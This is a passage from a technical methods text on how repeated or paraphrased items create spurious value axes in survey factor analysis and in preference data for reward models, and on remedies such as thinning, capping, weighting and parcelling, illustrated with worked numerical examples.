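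### One item per cluster

The analyst thins every cluster in the dataset to one item, including clusters that nobody suspects, because thinning only the animal items would give other repeated subjects more influence. The result can depend on which items are kept, so it is better to draw one at random from each cluster, refit the model, and repeat the process a few hundred times. If an axis returns in nearly every draw, items outside its cluster support it. An axis that disappears could still be a narrow value, for the reason given above, so the analyst applies the next test to it.

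### New items in different words and forms

If the animal axis reflects an attitude, it should also predict answers to questions that look nothing like the original six. The researcher could ask whether shops should sell eggs from caged hens, have people divide an imaginary donation among charities, or describe a farmer's dilemma and ask what the farmer should do. Changing the form as well as the words matters because people's habits in answering agree-or-disagree statements can affect their answers to all six.

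The correlations between old and new items can then be used to separate the effect of the attitude from the effect of the wording. In the twenty-item survey, two of the original animal items correlate at 0.70, and compassion accounts for 0.30 of that. Suppose the new items measure compassion and the attitude to animals as strongly as the old ones, but correlate with them at only 0.45. The attitude then accounts for 0.15, and the other 0.25 came from the wording. If the survey had contained six animal items as varied as these, its second eigenvalue would have been 1.20 instead of 1.94. Parallel analysis requires 1.44 with 500 respondents, so the attitude would be real but too weak to produce its own axis from six items.

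Wording affects how people judge prompts, at least for some people. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. For three pairs of prompts with the same meaning, they had 281 cases where one person rated both versions. The two ratings were within 15 points in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated one version of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 and the other version 0.

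### The family-held-out test

In a family-held-out test, the analyst removes an entire prompt family, fits the axes to the remaining data, and checks whether the suspect axis still appears and still predicts. Setting aside a random tenth of the comparisons, as is usual, does not test this because nearly every family in the test set will also be in the training set. This was probably true of LoRe's test on PRISM.

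Holding out whole conversations is better, but not enough. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that a conversation in PRISM or Community Alignment typically covers a single topic, so splitting one between training and test would leak the topic. But hundreds of conversations may cover the same topic, and the analyst has to hold out all of them together.

Refitting can rotate the axes or change their order, so comparing them needs some care. If the analysis produced scores for each person, the analyst can correlate the old scores with the new. In the compassion survey, removing all six animal items leaves one axis. Scores on it correlate at 0.90 with scores on the original first axis, so the broad value remains, while the animal axis has no counterpart.

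With embeddings, the analyst can ask how much of the old direction lies in the space spanned by the new axes. Let v be the old direction, scaled to length 1, and let u₁ to u_k be the new axes, at right angles to one another and also of length 1. The overlap is

(v · u₁)² + (v · u₂)² + ... + (v · u_k)²

which is 1 if the new axes can reproduce the old direction completely and 0 if they miss it. In 2,048 dimensions, 100 axes would cover about 5% of a random direction, so an overlap of 0.05 is no evidence of survival. As a further control, the analyst can remove other families of similar size one at a time. If the suspect axis changes just as much when the data lose their cooking prompts, the whole solution is unstable and its response to losing the abortion prompts means little.

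The analyst should test prediction in both directions. If axes fitted without the family predict people's choices within it, a broader value already explains much of what the family measures. The analyst can also estimate people's positions on the suspect axis from the family alone and check whether those positions help predict choices on other subjects. For example, if people's answers about abortion helped predict their choices on embryo research but not on vaccination, that would be good evidence of a narrow value but not of a general concern with autonomy.

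An axis that predicts nothing outside its own family of items is not a broad value. It may still be a narrow real value rather than an artefact, because an attitude to one subject may have no consequences for any other.

### Prediction of an outside criterion

A real value should also predict something other than answers to similar items. To test this, the analyst picks a criterion, such as donations or purchases, and predicts it from the broad axes. The analyst then adds the suspect axis and measures how much the prediction improves for people whose data were not used to fit the model.

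Suppose compassion correlates at 0.20 with how little meat people buy, and the separate attitude to animals correlates at 0.35. If we knew everyone's compassion exactly, it would explain 4% of the variance in meat-buying. Adding one of the animal items would explain another 7%, and adding all six would explain about 11% beyond compassion. The attitude therefore improves the prediction, and a single item provides most of the improvement, much as the best single items did in the study of body mass.

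A criterion is of little use if it is too close to the items. After Arumäe and colleagues removed the two explicit questions about eating from the BMI study, the strongest item among the factors was "Am able to control my cravings", which many people would take to be about food. They also point to earlier work in which an impulsiveness scale predicted BMI only because two of its items were about eating, so attributing that result to impulsiveness would mislead researchers.

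A narrow axis can also improve a prediction just by adding information about a broad one. The animal items measure compassion too, which fourteen other items measure imperfectly, so the analyst should compare the gain from the animal axis with the gain from six extra compassion items, each on a different new topic. If the prediction does not improve, the result is harder to interpret, because the attitude may be real but the criterion badly chosen.

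### Another population

Giving the same questions to new people is a weak test of whether an axis is an artefact of those questions. In the BMI study, the loadings of the 82 retained items correlated at 0.83 between two datasets. This makes chance an unlikely explanation for the factors, but repetition among the items could still explain them, because both groups answered questions from the same pool.

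The test is more useful if the second population also answers the new items. An axis that reappears only with the old wording is probably an artefact of that wording. If it appears with neither wording, people there may not differ much on the subject. In a country where nearly everyone agrees about abortion, for example, opinions on it vary too little to produce much of an axis, even though people may hold them strongly.

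### Rating scales, wording and meaningless items

An analyst can also misidentify the cause of an extra axis. Some extra axes are not caused by repeated subjects, and thinning the clusters will not remove them.

Coarse answer scales are one source of spurious dimensions. *Risky Business* simulated 2,400 datasets in which every item measured the same single dimension on a five-point scale. With ten items, parallel analysis found extra factors in 36% of the datasets when attitudes were normally distributed and in 43% when they were skewed. The Kaiser rule did worse, finding extra factors in up to 63%.

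The trouble comes from items that differ in popularity. Suppose two yes-or-no items measure the same value perfectly, but 90% of people agree with one and 50% with the other. Their correlation cannot exceed 0.33, whereas two items that both get 90% agreement can correlate at 1, so the popular items cluster together. Polychoric correlations, which extend tetrachoric ones to scales with more than two answers, reduced the error rates of parallel analysis in the simulations to 5% and 16%. Even with polychoric correlations, the usual tests of model fit rejected the correct one-factor model most of the time.

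Preference data can be even coarser. PRISM has ratings from 1 to 100, but annotators for Community Alignment marked only the best of four responses, so their ranking of the other three is unknown. An analyst with PRISM-style ratings can convert them to simple choices and refit the model. If a new axis appears that separates lopsided comparisons from evenly split ones, the answer format is probably the cause.

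The direction of an item's wording can also produce a spurious axis. *Disentangling Wording and Substantive Factors in the Spiritual Well-Being Scale* analyses the answers of 371 people, aged about 83, to a twenty-item scale designed to measure two factors, religious and existential well-being. Parallel analysis suggested three or four factors. The first two matched the intended factors, and nearly all the items on each additional factor were worded in the same direction, either positive or negative. The researchers then fitted a model in which every item had both a content factor and a wording factor. This model fitted better than the two-factor model, but still not well.

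Combining current church members with other people may also have contributed. Religious and existential well-being correlated at 0.59 among the church members and at −0.15 among the rest. Someone who strongly disagrees that God loves them may be an unhappy believer or a contented atheist, and a single analysis treats the two answers as the same. But analysing the church members alone still suggested three or four factors, so mixing the groups cannot be the whole explanation.

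Even items without meaning can produce tidy factors. In *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*, Arias, Ponce and colleagues (2020) gave 610 people eight statements about whether intelligence can change, with "intelligence" replaced by the invented word "gavagai". Cronbach's alpha was 0.92. When asked afterwards, 81% of participants said they had given the word a meaning, such as intelligence or personality, so they had in effect answered a sensible question eight times. Among those who had given it no meaning, alpha was only 0.55.

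In a second study, 548 people rated how well seven invented adjectives, including "cethonit" and "wirington", described them. Alpha was 0.89, and a single factor fitted the ratings almost perfectly, better than it fitted the same people's answers to a real extraversion scale. Further analysis found three groups of participants with no natural order between them, which factor analysis had represented as one continuous trait. Some participants stayed near the midpoint, some rejected every adjective, and some answered more or less at random.

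A researcher can test for answering habits by including a few items to which no value is relevant. If people's positions on the animal axis predict their answers to "I am wirington", the axis at least partly reflects answering habits. Preference datasets sometimes contain such items by accident. Ghafouri and colleagues found a PRISM participant who rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

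### Stable disagreement about the task

Preference data are also hard to interpret because annotators may differ in what they think they are judging. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) examines what an analyst can learn about disagreement from different kinds of feedback. Suppose people split evenly between two responses. They may belong to two firm camps, each may be choosing almost at random, or most may have no preference and choose only because the form requires it. If each person chooses once and anonymously, all three cases produce the same data, so an analyst cannot distinguish them even with more responses.

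Asking the same people twice isolates the stable part. Code the two choices as +1 and −1, and let τ be the variance between people in their average choice. Saravanan and colleagues prove that

τ = 2 × (D_diff − D_same)

where D_diff is how often two different people disagree and D_same is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier choice. If different people disagree 45% of the time and the same person 15% of the time, τ is 0.60. If both figures are 45%, it is zero, and there is no stable difference for a value axis to describe. An option to abstain separately reveals how many people have no preference. The proof assumes that the second choice is a fresh one. People who remember their first answer and repeat it will make τ look too large.

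A high τ is necessary for a value axis, but Saravanan and colleagues caution that stable differences may come from values, from different standards, or from different understandings of the task. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply that reading steadily enough to pass every test of consistency. If the analyst builds an axis from their disagreement, it will measure how they read one word of the instructions.

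Saravanan and colleagues checked their results only on synthetic data, so it is unknown how much of the stable disagreement in real datasets is of this kind. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing annotators and checking whether items work the same way in different groups. The developer could test this more decisively by randomly assigning annotators to instructions that define the task differently, such as "choose the answer closest to your own view" and "choose the answer that would be fairest to readers on both sides". If people's positions on the axis depend heavily on which instruction they got, the axis partly measures how they interpret the task.

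### An abortion axis

Movva and colleagues found a feature in PRISM for substantive replies about abortion, which shows how narrow a learned dimension can be. The following case is invented, but an analyst could run the same tests on a real one.

A developer has 50,000 comparisons from 2,000 people, and 5,000 of the comparisons use the template "Should abortion be legal if ...?" The third-largest axis separates people who choose responses about a woman's right to decide from people who choose responses about protecting the unborn. The developer names it "autonomy versus protection of life".

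Cutting the template to 100 comparisons removes the axis from the top twenty, so its rank of third came from repetition. The developer then writes 400 new comparisons about abortion, including short stories, advice to a friend and summaries of court rulings. Both responses in each comparison answer fully, so a dislike of refusals cannot explain the choices. The broad axes predict 61% of these choices, and adding the abortion axis raises that to 72%. People evidently have an attitude to abortion that does not depend on the template.

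The evidence supports the axis's name less well. When the developer fits the data without any abortion prompts, no similar axis appears. People's positions on the original axis improve prediction accuracy from 62% to 68% for embryo research and from 63% to 66% for assisted dying, but make no difference for compulsory vaccination, drug laws or seat belts, where a general concern with autonomy ought to matter.

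As an external criterion, the developer lets each participant give a small bonus to one of several charities. The axis helps predict who chooses either of the two charities that campaign on abortion, but not who chooses the others. In a second country, the new items correlate with each other as they did in the first, but nine people in ten are on the same side and the axis accounts for very little variance.

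The developer also repeats some comparisons a month later. Two different annotators disagree 45% of the time, while the same annotator changes their answer 15% of the time, so the differences between people are stable. The developer then learns from interviews that about a quarter of the annotators had been choosing whichever response took no side, regardless of their own views. The axis puts them in the middle, next to people who are torn about abortion. Repeating the comparisons could not have exposed this, because these annotators chose the same way each time.

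The developer could reasonably keep the axis for predicting choices about abortion, and perhaps embryo research, after finding a way to identify the annotators who were rewarding neutrality. The developer should call it an attitude to abortion. Its original rank reflects how often the template was used, so it does not justify claiming that autonomy is the third most important value dividing these 2,000 people.

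## Removing or down-weighting repeated items

An analyst who has found a family of repeated items can keep one of them, cap the number that stay, or keep them all and give each less weight. All three methods reduce the family's influence on the axes, but they can also discard some of the information in the repeated answers.

### Keeping one representative

The simplest remedy is to keep one item from each near-paraphrase cluster. In the compassion survey, this barely affects the measurement of compassion. With one animal item among the fifteen that remain, compassion accounts for 86.5% of the variance in the total score, and the best weighting of all twenty items would raise that only to 87.0%. The loss is larger for anyone studying attitudes to animals, because error makes up 30% of the variance in one animal item but only about 7% in the average of six.

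The obvious item to keep is the one with the clearest wording. "Hurting animals is wrong" is probably better than "people should not cause animals pain", since some respondents have trouble with "not". If different people answered different items, it may be better to keep the one with the most respondents, because its correlations with the other items will be more precise.

Unique Variable Analysis, the network method for finding redundant items, has its own rules for choosing which item to keep, and the EGAnet software can apply them automatically. For a pair, the software compares each item's highest overlap with any item outside the pair and keeps the one with the lower value. If one paraphrase has an overlap of 0.23 with an item about prisoners and the other never exceeds 0.15, the software keeps the second. For three or more items, it keeps the most typical member, meaning the one with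 the highest average overlap with the rest of the cluster. Adding a third paraphrase can therefore change which of the original two is kept.

These rules ignore what the items cover. For example, one of the animal items might be the only item in the survey that mentions farming. The tutorial *Exploratory Graph Analysis* advises checking an item's coverage, response format and role before removing it. In preference data, the analyst also has to compare the responses, because the most frequently judged prompt in a family may have two responses that hardly differ.

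The analyst should set a rule for choosing which item to keep from each cluster before looking at the axes, because keeping the item that loads most heavily on a favoured axis would help preserve that axis. The analyst should then refit with other representatives, using the same random draws that test whether an axis survives thinning. If people's scores change only when one particular item is the representative, that item may not be a paraphrase. If they change with every draw, the axis depends on details of wording, and the analyst should keep several items from each cluster.

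### Capping each family

Chatbot Arena capped repeated prompts in 2024 because many first-time users typed "hello" or something like it. It kept only 25 occurrences of each of the most common 0.1% of prompts, which was the frequency at the 99.9th percentile. This removed about 8.6% of the votes (Li, Chiang and Dunlap, 2024, *Introducing Hard Prompts Category in Chatbot Arena*).

The cap applied to each prompt separately, not to families of similar prompts. It affected about 1,000 prompts, mostly greetings in different languages, so roughly 25,000 votes on them remained. That may be fine for ranking models, which was the purpose, but someone looking for value axes would want to cap the greetings as a group.

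Movva and colleagues included at most 1,000 examples from each forum in their Reddit data. They list no similar limit on topics in PRISM, where they found the feature for abortion prompts.

The size of the cap can determine whether a family produces an axis. In the invented dataset of 550,000 comparisons, one family makes up 5% and has a variance of 30 along its direction. A cap of 5,500 comparisons lowers the overall variance along that direction from 2.45 to 1.30, which is still above the 1.13 expected from noise. A cap of 1,000 lowers it to 1.06, and the family no longer produces a detectable axis. It therefore makes sense to try several caps and report all the results, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the choice.

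A cap also wastes data. Weighting each of the family's 27,500 comparisons by 1,000/27,500 has the same average effect as keeping 1,000 at random, and the result doesn't depend on which comparisons are drawn.

### Weighting questionnaire items

The analyst weights an item by multiplying its column in the people-by-items table by a constant. This multiplies the item's variance by the square of the constant, so to reduce the influence of each of six paraphrases to one-sixth, the analyst uses 1/√6, or about 0.41. Each paraphrase then has a variance of 1/6, and the six variances add up to that of one ordinary item.

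The analyst must work with covariances from this point. Computing correlations would rescale every item to a variance of 1 and undo the weights. For the twenty-item survey, the small matrix with one row per block becomes:

| | Distinct items | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct items | 4.90 | 1.12 |
| Paraphrases | 1.12 | 0.75 |

Its eigenvalues are 5.18 and 0.47. Of the remaining axes, thirteen have eigenvalues of 0.70 and five have eigenvalues of 0.05. No eigenvalue after the first exceeds 0.70, so the animal axis no longer stands out, although all twenty items are still in the analysis.

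Down-weighting repeated items by multiplying their scores by a constant works for principal components, but not for every kind of factor analysis. The common maximum-likelihood method adjusts for the scale of each item, so it returns the same factors whatever the constant. With that method, the analyst has to remove items or change the model.

### How many items a cluster is worth

Weights of 1/√6 treat six paraphrases as a single item. That is slightly harsh, because six answers contain less error than one. A standard formula gives the effective number of items in a cluster of m items that correlate at r:

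m / (1 + (m − 1)r)

The average of m standardized items that correlate with each other at r has a variance of (1 + (m − 1)r)/m, and the average of k uncorrelated ones has a variance of 1/k. The two variances are equal when k = m/(1 + (m − 1)r), so six items that correlate at 0.70 count as 6/4.5, or about 1.33, uncorrelated items.

But some of that 0.70 comes from compassion, which makes the distinct items correlate as well. By the same formula, six distinct items that correlate at 0.30 count as only 2.4 items, and nobody would want to down-weight them for measuring compassion. A better r for setting weights is the correlation that remains after accounting for compassion. For the paraphrases, that is 0.57, so they count as 1.56 items.

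To apply this, the analyst multiplies the scores on each paraphrase by √(1.56/6), or 0.51. The largest eigenvalue is then 5.37, the same as for a hypothetical survey with 15.56 distinct items. This removes the second axis but keeps the small amount of information that the paraphrases add about compassion.

| Treatment of the six paraphrases | Largest eigenvalue | Next largest | Their share of the first axis |
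|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all, equal weights | 7.46 | 1.94 | 46% |
| Keep two | 5.55 | 1.05 | 15% |
| Keep one | 5.20 | 0.70 | 7% |
| Keep all, count as 1 item | 5.18 | 0.70 | 6% |
| Keep all, count as 1.56 items | 5.37 | 0.70 | 10% |

For close paraphrases, the choice between the last three rows hardly matters. But full inverse weighting over-corrects badly when a family is large and loosely related. For example, forty prompts about medical ethics might have a remaining correlation of only 0.05, making them equivalent to 13.6 independent items, but inverse weighting would count them as one.

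In practice, the analyst has to estimate the remaining correlation. Fitting one factor to all twenty items gives an estimate of 0.31. The cluster then counts as 2.35 items, and the second eigenvalue is 1.00, right at the Kaiser threshold. Including only two paraphrases at a time gives a better estimate of 0.53, which lowers the second eigenvalue to 0.74.

### Weighting comparisons

When the data are a list of comparisons, the analyst weights rows. The simplest weight is w = 1/n for each comparison in a family of n, which gives every family the same total. For difference vectors d, measured from their weighted average, the covariance matrix is

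S = Σ w·ddᵀ / Σ w

Suppose the 550,000 comparisons fall into 1,000 families, the largest of which has 27,500. Weighting each comparison by 1/n, where n is the size of its family, cuts the largest family's share from 5% to 0.1% and the variance along its direction from 2.45 to 1.03. If the other families are all the same size, a gentler weight of 1/√n cuts the share to about 0.7% and the variance to 1.21.

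Inverse weighting gives one-off prompts too much weight when there are many of them. A prompt that only one person wrote is a family of one, so it gets as much weight as all 27,500 comparisons together. If half the dataset were one-offs and the other half fell into 1,000 families, the one-offs would get 99.6% of the weight. Setting a maximum total weight for each family prevents this. With a maximum of 1,000, comparisons in smaller families keep a weight of 1 and those in larger families get 1,000/n, which is the weighted form of the cap.

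Down-weighting needs extra care in low-rank reward models. LoRe, which learns a few shared reward functions, divides each person's loss by their number of comparisons. If six of a person's ten comparisons come from one template, giving each of the six a weight of 1/6 lowers the template's share of that person's loss from 60% to 20%. But if all ten come from the template, dividing by the person's total weight cancels the down-weighting. A thousand people who judged only abortion prompts would still have the same total weight as any other thousand people, and the analyst would have to decide whether that is right.

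### Cloned responses

The methods described so far require the analyst to sort items into families first. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, avoid this step by calculating weights directly from the distances between embeddings. Their problem comes from voting theory, where adding a near-copy of one candidate can change which of the others wins under some voting rules. Near-copies of a response can affect a reward model in the same way.

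The usual way to fit a reward model is regularised maximum likelihood, which finds the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable, with a penalty on large rewards. When every pair of responses has enough comparisons, this method ranks responses by their average win rate against all responses in the dataset. The average includes any copies, so they can distort the ranking.

Procaccia and colleagues prove this with an example of three responses, and their experiment applies the same pattern of preferences to descriptions of Paris. 40% of people prefer romance, then art, then food; 30% prefer food, then romance, then art; and 30% prefer art, then food, then romance. The average win rates below use the strengths of preference from the proof and count a response against itself as a tie.

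| Description | Three responses | After adding a copy of food |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 53% | 51% |
| Art | 50% | 53% |
| Food | 47% | 48% |

Art beats food 64% of the time, while romance beats food only 45% of the time. Adding a second copy of food therefore helps art and hurts romance, which changes the top response even though people's preferences stay the same.

The proposed remedy gives each response a weight equal to the share of the embedding space that lies closer to it than to any other response in the dataset. Responses in a crowded region each get a small share. Procaccia and colleagues then minimise

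−Σ w(x)w(y)·p(x ≻ y)·log σ(r(x) − r(y)) + (λ/2) Σ w(x)r(x)²

Here p(x ≻ y) is how often people prefer x to y, r is the reward, σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding a copy of a response provably changes the rewards by an arbitrarily small amount if the copy is close enough to the original. The proof assumes that each person values similar responses similarly and that the data give the true win rate for every pair.

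In the experiment, a language model wrote the descriptions and simulated the annotators. One dataset had 1,000 comparisons of descriptions about romance, art and food. A second dataset of the same size also included descriptions focused on restaurants, which were near-copies of the food descriptions. The standard method ranked romance highest on the first dataset and art highest on the second. With the weights, each topic's average reward hardly changed between the datasets. Procaccia and colleagues chose this case to expose the problem and caution that it does not show how often clones matter in practice.

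Removing exact copies would not have been enough, because the restaurant descriptions were new text. *Independence of Approximate Clones* (2026) reports a similar difficulty in elections. Some voting rules are unaffected by perfect clones, but this guarantee generally fails for approximate ones. Those rules still worked well on many real datasets, and they worked better the closer the clones were to perfect.

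### Problems with distance-based weights

The weights can be very uneven within a cluster. Procaccia and colleagues give an example with points in a square, where a response at one corner has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-copy a short distance along the edge, the copy gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025, though the pair's total rises only slightly, to 0.42. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, object that close neighbours can get entirely different weights, and propose weights that avoid this problem. They suggest political questionnaires as one use.

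They also prove that no rule can meet three reasonable demands at once: treat symmetrical items alike, preserve every cluster's total weight, and always give near-copies nearly equal weights. Suppose a set contains one isolated item and a tight cluster of three, and the cluster gets half the weight. If two of the three are especially close, they might share one portion, getting 1/8 each while the third gets 1/4. If the three are equally far apart, each should get 1/6. As the cluster shrinks, the two arrangements become almost identical, but their weights still differ.

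Berriaud and Wattenhofer drop the fixed totals, so that adding a copy may shift weight among nearby items but not among distant ones. Prompt families are often nested. The prompts from one abortion template form a group within all the abortion prompts, which form a group within medical ethics, and the analyst has to decide at which level to share the weight.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guarantee holds only relative to the chosen embedding, distance and space of possible responses. The analyst no longer has to detect duplicates, but must still define what counts as close.

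The theorem guarantees robustness to duplicated responses for one reward function, and applying it to several value axes is an inference. Procaccia and colleagues expect similar results if the items are prompts paired with responses, which would cover prompt families, but they have not proved this. The proof also relies on an objective with a single, well-defined minimum, so that a small change in the data can move the answer only a little. Learned axes lack this guarantee, because when two axes account for nearly the same variance, a tiny change in the weights can swap their order or rotate them. The weights would probably still help, but the analyst would have to test this by adding copies and refitting.

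### What the corrections can cost

Unequal weights reduce precision. Suppose 500 families have 1,000 comparisons each and another 500 have 100 each. Inverse weighting gives the small families half the total weight, although they supply an eleventh of the data. By the usual formula for the effective size of a weighted sample, (Σw)²/Σw², the 550,000 comparisons give about as much precision as 182,000 equally weighted ones.

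The loss can be worse for a minority. If 5,000 comparisons use an abortion template and 150 of them (3%) come from members of a small religious group, randomly cutting the template to 100 comparisons leaves about three from that group. That is too few to show whether the group's preferences differ from everyone else's. Down-weighting comparisons instead of removing them avoids this loss, as does sampling separately from each group.

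A subject may also be common because people care about it. If a thousand people independently ask about abortion, that is some evidence that it matters to them. Counting the people who raised a subject unprompted is a better guide to its importance than counting prompts, because a thousand prompts from a developer's script are not such evidence. But a subject's popularity does not measure how much people disagree about it, so an analyst can report the two separately and need not rank axes by popularity.

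No formula can give the correct share for each subject. By contrast, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes reweighting votes so that a model's score does not depend on how often Arena selects it. Arena can make this correction because it sets the selection probabilities, but nobody sets the probability that a user will ask about abortion, and it is unclear what a corrected figure would represent.

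The analyst has to fill this gap by choosing a cutoff for similarity. A loose cutoff might put abortion, contraception and fertility treatment in one family with one share of the weight, while a strict one might give each its own share. An analyst who already thinks of them as a single subject may choose the loose cutoff, find no separate axis for any of them, and take this as confirmation. Fixing the cutoff in advance prevents some of this. Reporting the axes under several cutoffs would show how much they depend on the choice.

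### Repeats as consistency checks

Deleting repeats also destroys evidence about whether people answer consistently. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of ratings in PRISM in which the same person had rated closely similar material. In 136 of these pairs (20%), the two ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100. The prompt, response and model were identical in 44 of those 136. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real preference, often because the content, such as a greeting, gave people nothing to have a preference about.

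Inconsistency can also affect the axes, because it is not always random. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An axis running from lenient to strict judges of harm could therefore partly reflect how consistently people answer. It is still unclear whether filtering or weighting annotators in this way produces better reward models.

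Most preference datasets have too few repeats for such checks, and Ghafouri and colleagues suggest adding a small set of repeated items on purpose. To keep these items from distorting the axes, the analyst can label them as replicates, give each set roughly the weight of one item when fitting the axes, and then use the individual answers to estimate error. In the compassion survey, the analyst can separate specific variance from error only for the repeated animal items.

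## Combining or modelling repeated items

Instead of deleting paraphrases or giving them less weight, an analyst can average them into one variable, or keep them separate and add a term to the model for what they share. Both approaches use every answer. Averaging is simpler, but it hides the problem without removing it if the wrong items are combined.

### What a parcel is

A parcel is a single variable made by averaging or summing each person's answers to several items. The analyst decides which items belong together and fits the factor model to the parcels. For example, in *Parceling in Structural Equation Modeling*, Little, Rioux and colleagues (2022) turn a nine-item scale into three parcels of three items each.

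Combining items into parcels goes back to the 1950s and to Raymond Cattell, the psychologist usually credited with the term "bloated". The practice is still common in structural equation modelling, which estimates factors and the relations between them in one model. Sterba and MacCallum (2010), in *Variability in Parameter Estimates and Model Fit Across Repeated Allocations of Items*, cite a review of psychology journals in which 20% of such analyses used parcels. Of these, 45% assigned items to parcels more or less at random, 15% used the items' content or loadings, and 40% did not report how they assigned items.

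Parcels are popular because averaging items reduces noise. Little and colleagues explain this by again dividing an answer into the broad trait, the specific part and the error. If the specific parts of two items are unrelated, their average keeps all the variance from the trait but only a quarter of each item's specific variance and error variance. With three items, the fraction is a ninth. In the twenty-item compassion survey, compassion accounts for 30% of the variance in one distinct item and 56% of the variance in the average of three.

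This depends on the specific parts being at most trivially correlated, as Little and colleagues point out, and paraphrases have nearly the same specific part. The average of m animal items has a variance of

λ² + σ² + 0.30/m

so only the error shrinks. In the average of three animal items, compassion accounts for 37.5% of the variance and the particular attitude to animals for 50%.

### Isolated and distributed parcels

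Cao and Liang (2025), in *Exploring the Effect of Item Parceling Strategies and Number of Items per Parcel*, distinguish two ways to parcel items that share something beyond the intended trait. Isolated parcelling puts these items in the same parcel, and distributed parcelling spreads them over different parcels. Other writers call the results homogeneous and heterogeneous parcels.

Suppose the analyst puts all six animal items in one parcel and leaves the fourteen distinct items separate. The parcel's variance is (1 + 5 × 0.70)/6 = 0.75, and its covariance with any distinct item is still 0.30. The correlation is therefore

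0.30 / √0.75 = 0.35

The table now has fifteen variables. Its largest eigenvalue is 5.29 and none of the others exceeds 0.70, so the animal axis is gone. A single factor reproduces the table exactly, with loadings of 0.55 for the distinct items and 0.63 for the parcel. The attitude to animals still makes up 53% of the parcel's variance, but no other variable shares it, so it counts as variance unique to the parcel and the factor measures compassion alone. In estimates of people's compassion from this model, the parcel counts for about as much as 1.56 distinct items, the same weight the gentler weighting formula gave.

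Now suppose the analyst builds six parcels, each from one animal item and two distinct items, and leaves out the remaining two distinct items. The sum of three such items has a variance of 3 + 6 × 0.30 = 4.80. Between two parcels there are nine pairs of items, one pair of paraphrases correlating at 0.70 and eight other pairs at 0.30, which add up to 3.10. The parcels therefore correlate at

3.10 / 4.80 = 0.65

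Again, one factor fits exactly, with high loadings of 0.80. But compassion accounts for only 2.70 of the 3.10 that the parcels share, and the attitude to animals accounts for the other 0.40, or 13%. Using fewer, larger parcels would not change this percentage as long as a third of the items in each were about animals.

The corresponding figure for the first axis of the original twenty items is 16%. Spreading the paraphrases therefore removes very little of the contamination, but it does remove the second axis, which was the analyst's best warning that something was wrong.

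The table compares these arrangements with an intermediate one, in which the six animal items form two parcels of three and twelve distinct items form four more parcels of the same size.

| Arrangement | Variables | Largest eigenvalue | Next largest | Does one factor fit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items separate | 20 | 7.46 | 1.94 | No |
| Animal items in one parcel, others separate | 15 | 5.29 | 0.70 | Yes, and it measures compassion |
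| Animal items in two of six parcels | 6 | 3.64 | 0.92 | No |
| Animal items spread over six parcels | 6 | 4.23 | 0.35 | Yes, but it mixes compassion with attitudes to animals |

In the intermediate arrangement, the two animal parcels correlate at 0.88, whereas a single factor would imply only 0.38, given their correlations with the other parcels. The Kaiser rule would still keep only one axis because the second eigenvalue is below 1. Assigning these eighteen items to parcels at random would also usually produce an intermediate arrangement, since only about 4% of random assignments put exactly one animal item in each parcel.

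Simulations have given similar results. Cao and Liang describe earlier work by Bandalos in which tests rejected a wrong model less often with distributed parcels than with isolated parcels or separate items. Cao and Liang themselves simulated two groups of people answering 48 items, a quarter or half of which worked differently in the two groups. Isolated parcels tended to make this difference easier to detect, and distributed parcels made it harder.

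The earlier case of a translator who chose too mild a word for "pain" shows why. Suppose the word raises the average answer to every animal item by 0.30. If the animal items are isolated in one parcel, that parcel's average rises by 0.30 and the other fourteen variables don't change, so the analyst can see that something is odd about the animal items. If the items are spread over six parcels, each parcel's average rises by 0.10, and the people who answered in that language simply look more compassionate.

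### Fewer variables, fewer dimensions

A questionnaire's scale scores are also parcels, usually of seven or more items, and factoring them tends to give far fewer dimensions than factoring the items. In *The Structure of Character Strengths*, Najderska and Cieciuch (2018) factored both the items and the scale scores from 908 Polish adults. Their questionnaire has 213 items on 24 strengths, such as kindness, humour and persistence. Parallel analysis suggested 17 factors for the items but only four for the scale scores.

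Many of the 17 factors cover much more than one question, so finding only four factors in the scale scores does not show that the other thirteen were bloated specific factors. One of the 17 consists of eight items on spirituality and one item on gratitude, and another consists entirely of items on self-regulation. The four factors from the scale scores group whole strengths together. Persistence, self-regulation and judgment, for instance, belong to a restraint factor. Items on the same strength correlate more with each other than with other items, whether or not any are paraphrases, so the analysis of items finds factors about as broad as a strength. Once the researchers have averaged each strength's items into a score, the analysis can find only what different strengths have in common.

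Najderska and Cieciuch also factored the 17 factors, and parallel analysis again suggested four. Three of these could be interpreted similarly to factors from the scale scores, so the counts of 17 and four mostly describe different levels of one hierarchy. Redundant wording may have contributed to the difference, but the study did not test for it. At least one of the 17 factors looks like a different kind of artefact, since it groups reversed items on subjects as unrelated as gratitude, beauty and physical danger.

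Likewise, if a developer averaged people's choices in preference data by topic, the number of value axes would probably fall even if no two prompts were alike, so the fall alone would not show that the lost axes were spurious. To isolate the effect of repetition, the developer would have to combine only the near-paraphrases and leave the other prompts separate.

### The dispute over parcels

Todd Little and various colleagues have defended parcels since 2002, provided that the analyst builds them with a good knowledge of the items. *Why the Items versus Parcels Controversy Needn't Be One* (Little, Rhemtulla and colleagues, 2013) is a qualified defence. Cao and Liang quote its remark that parcels can have "terrible effects under certain circumstances and brilliant effects under other circumstances".

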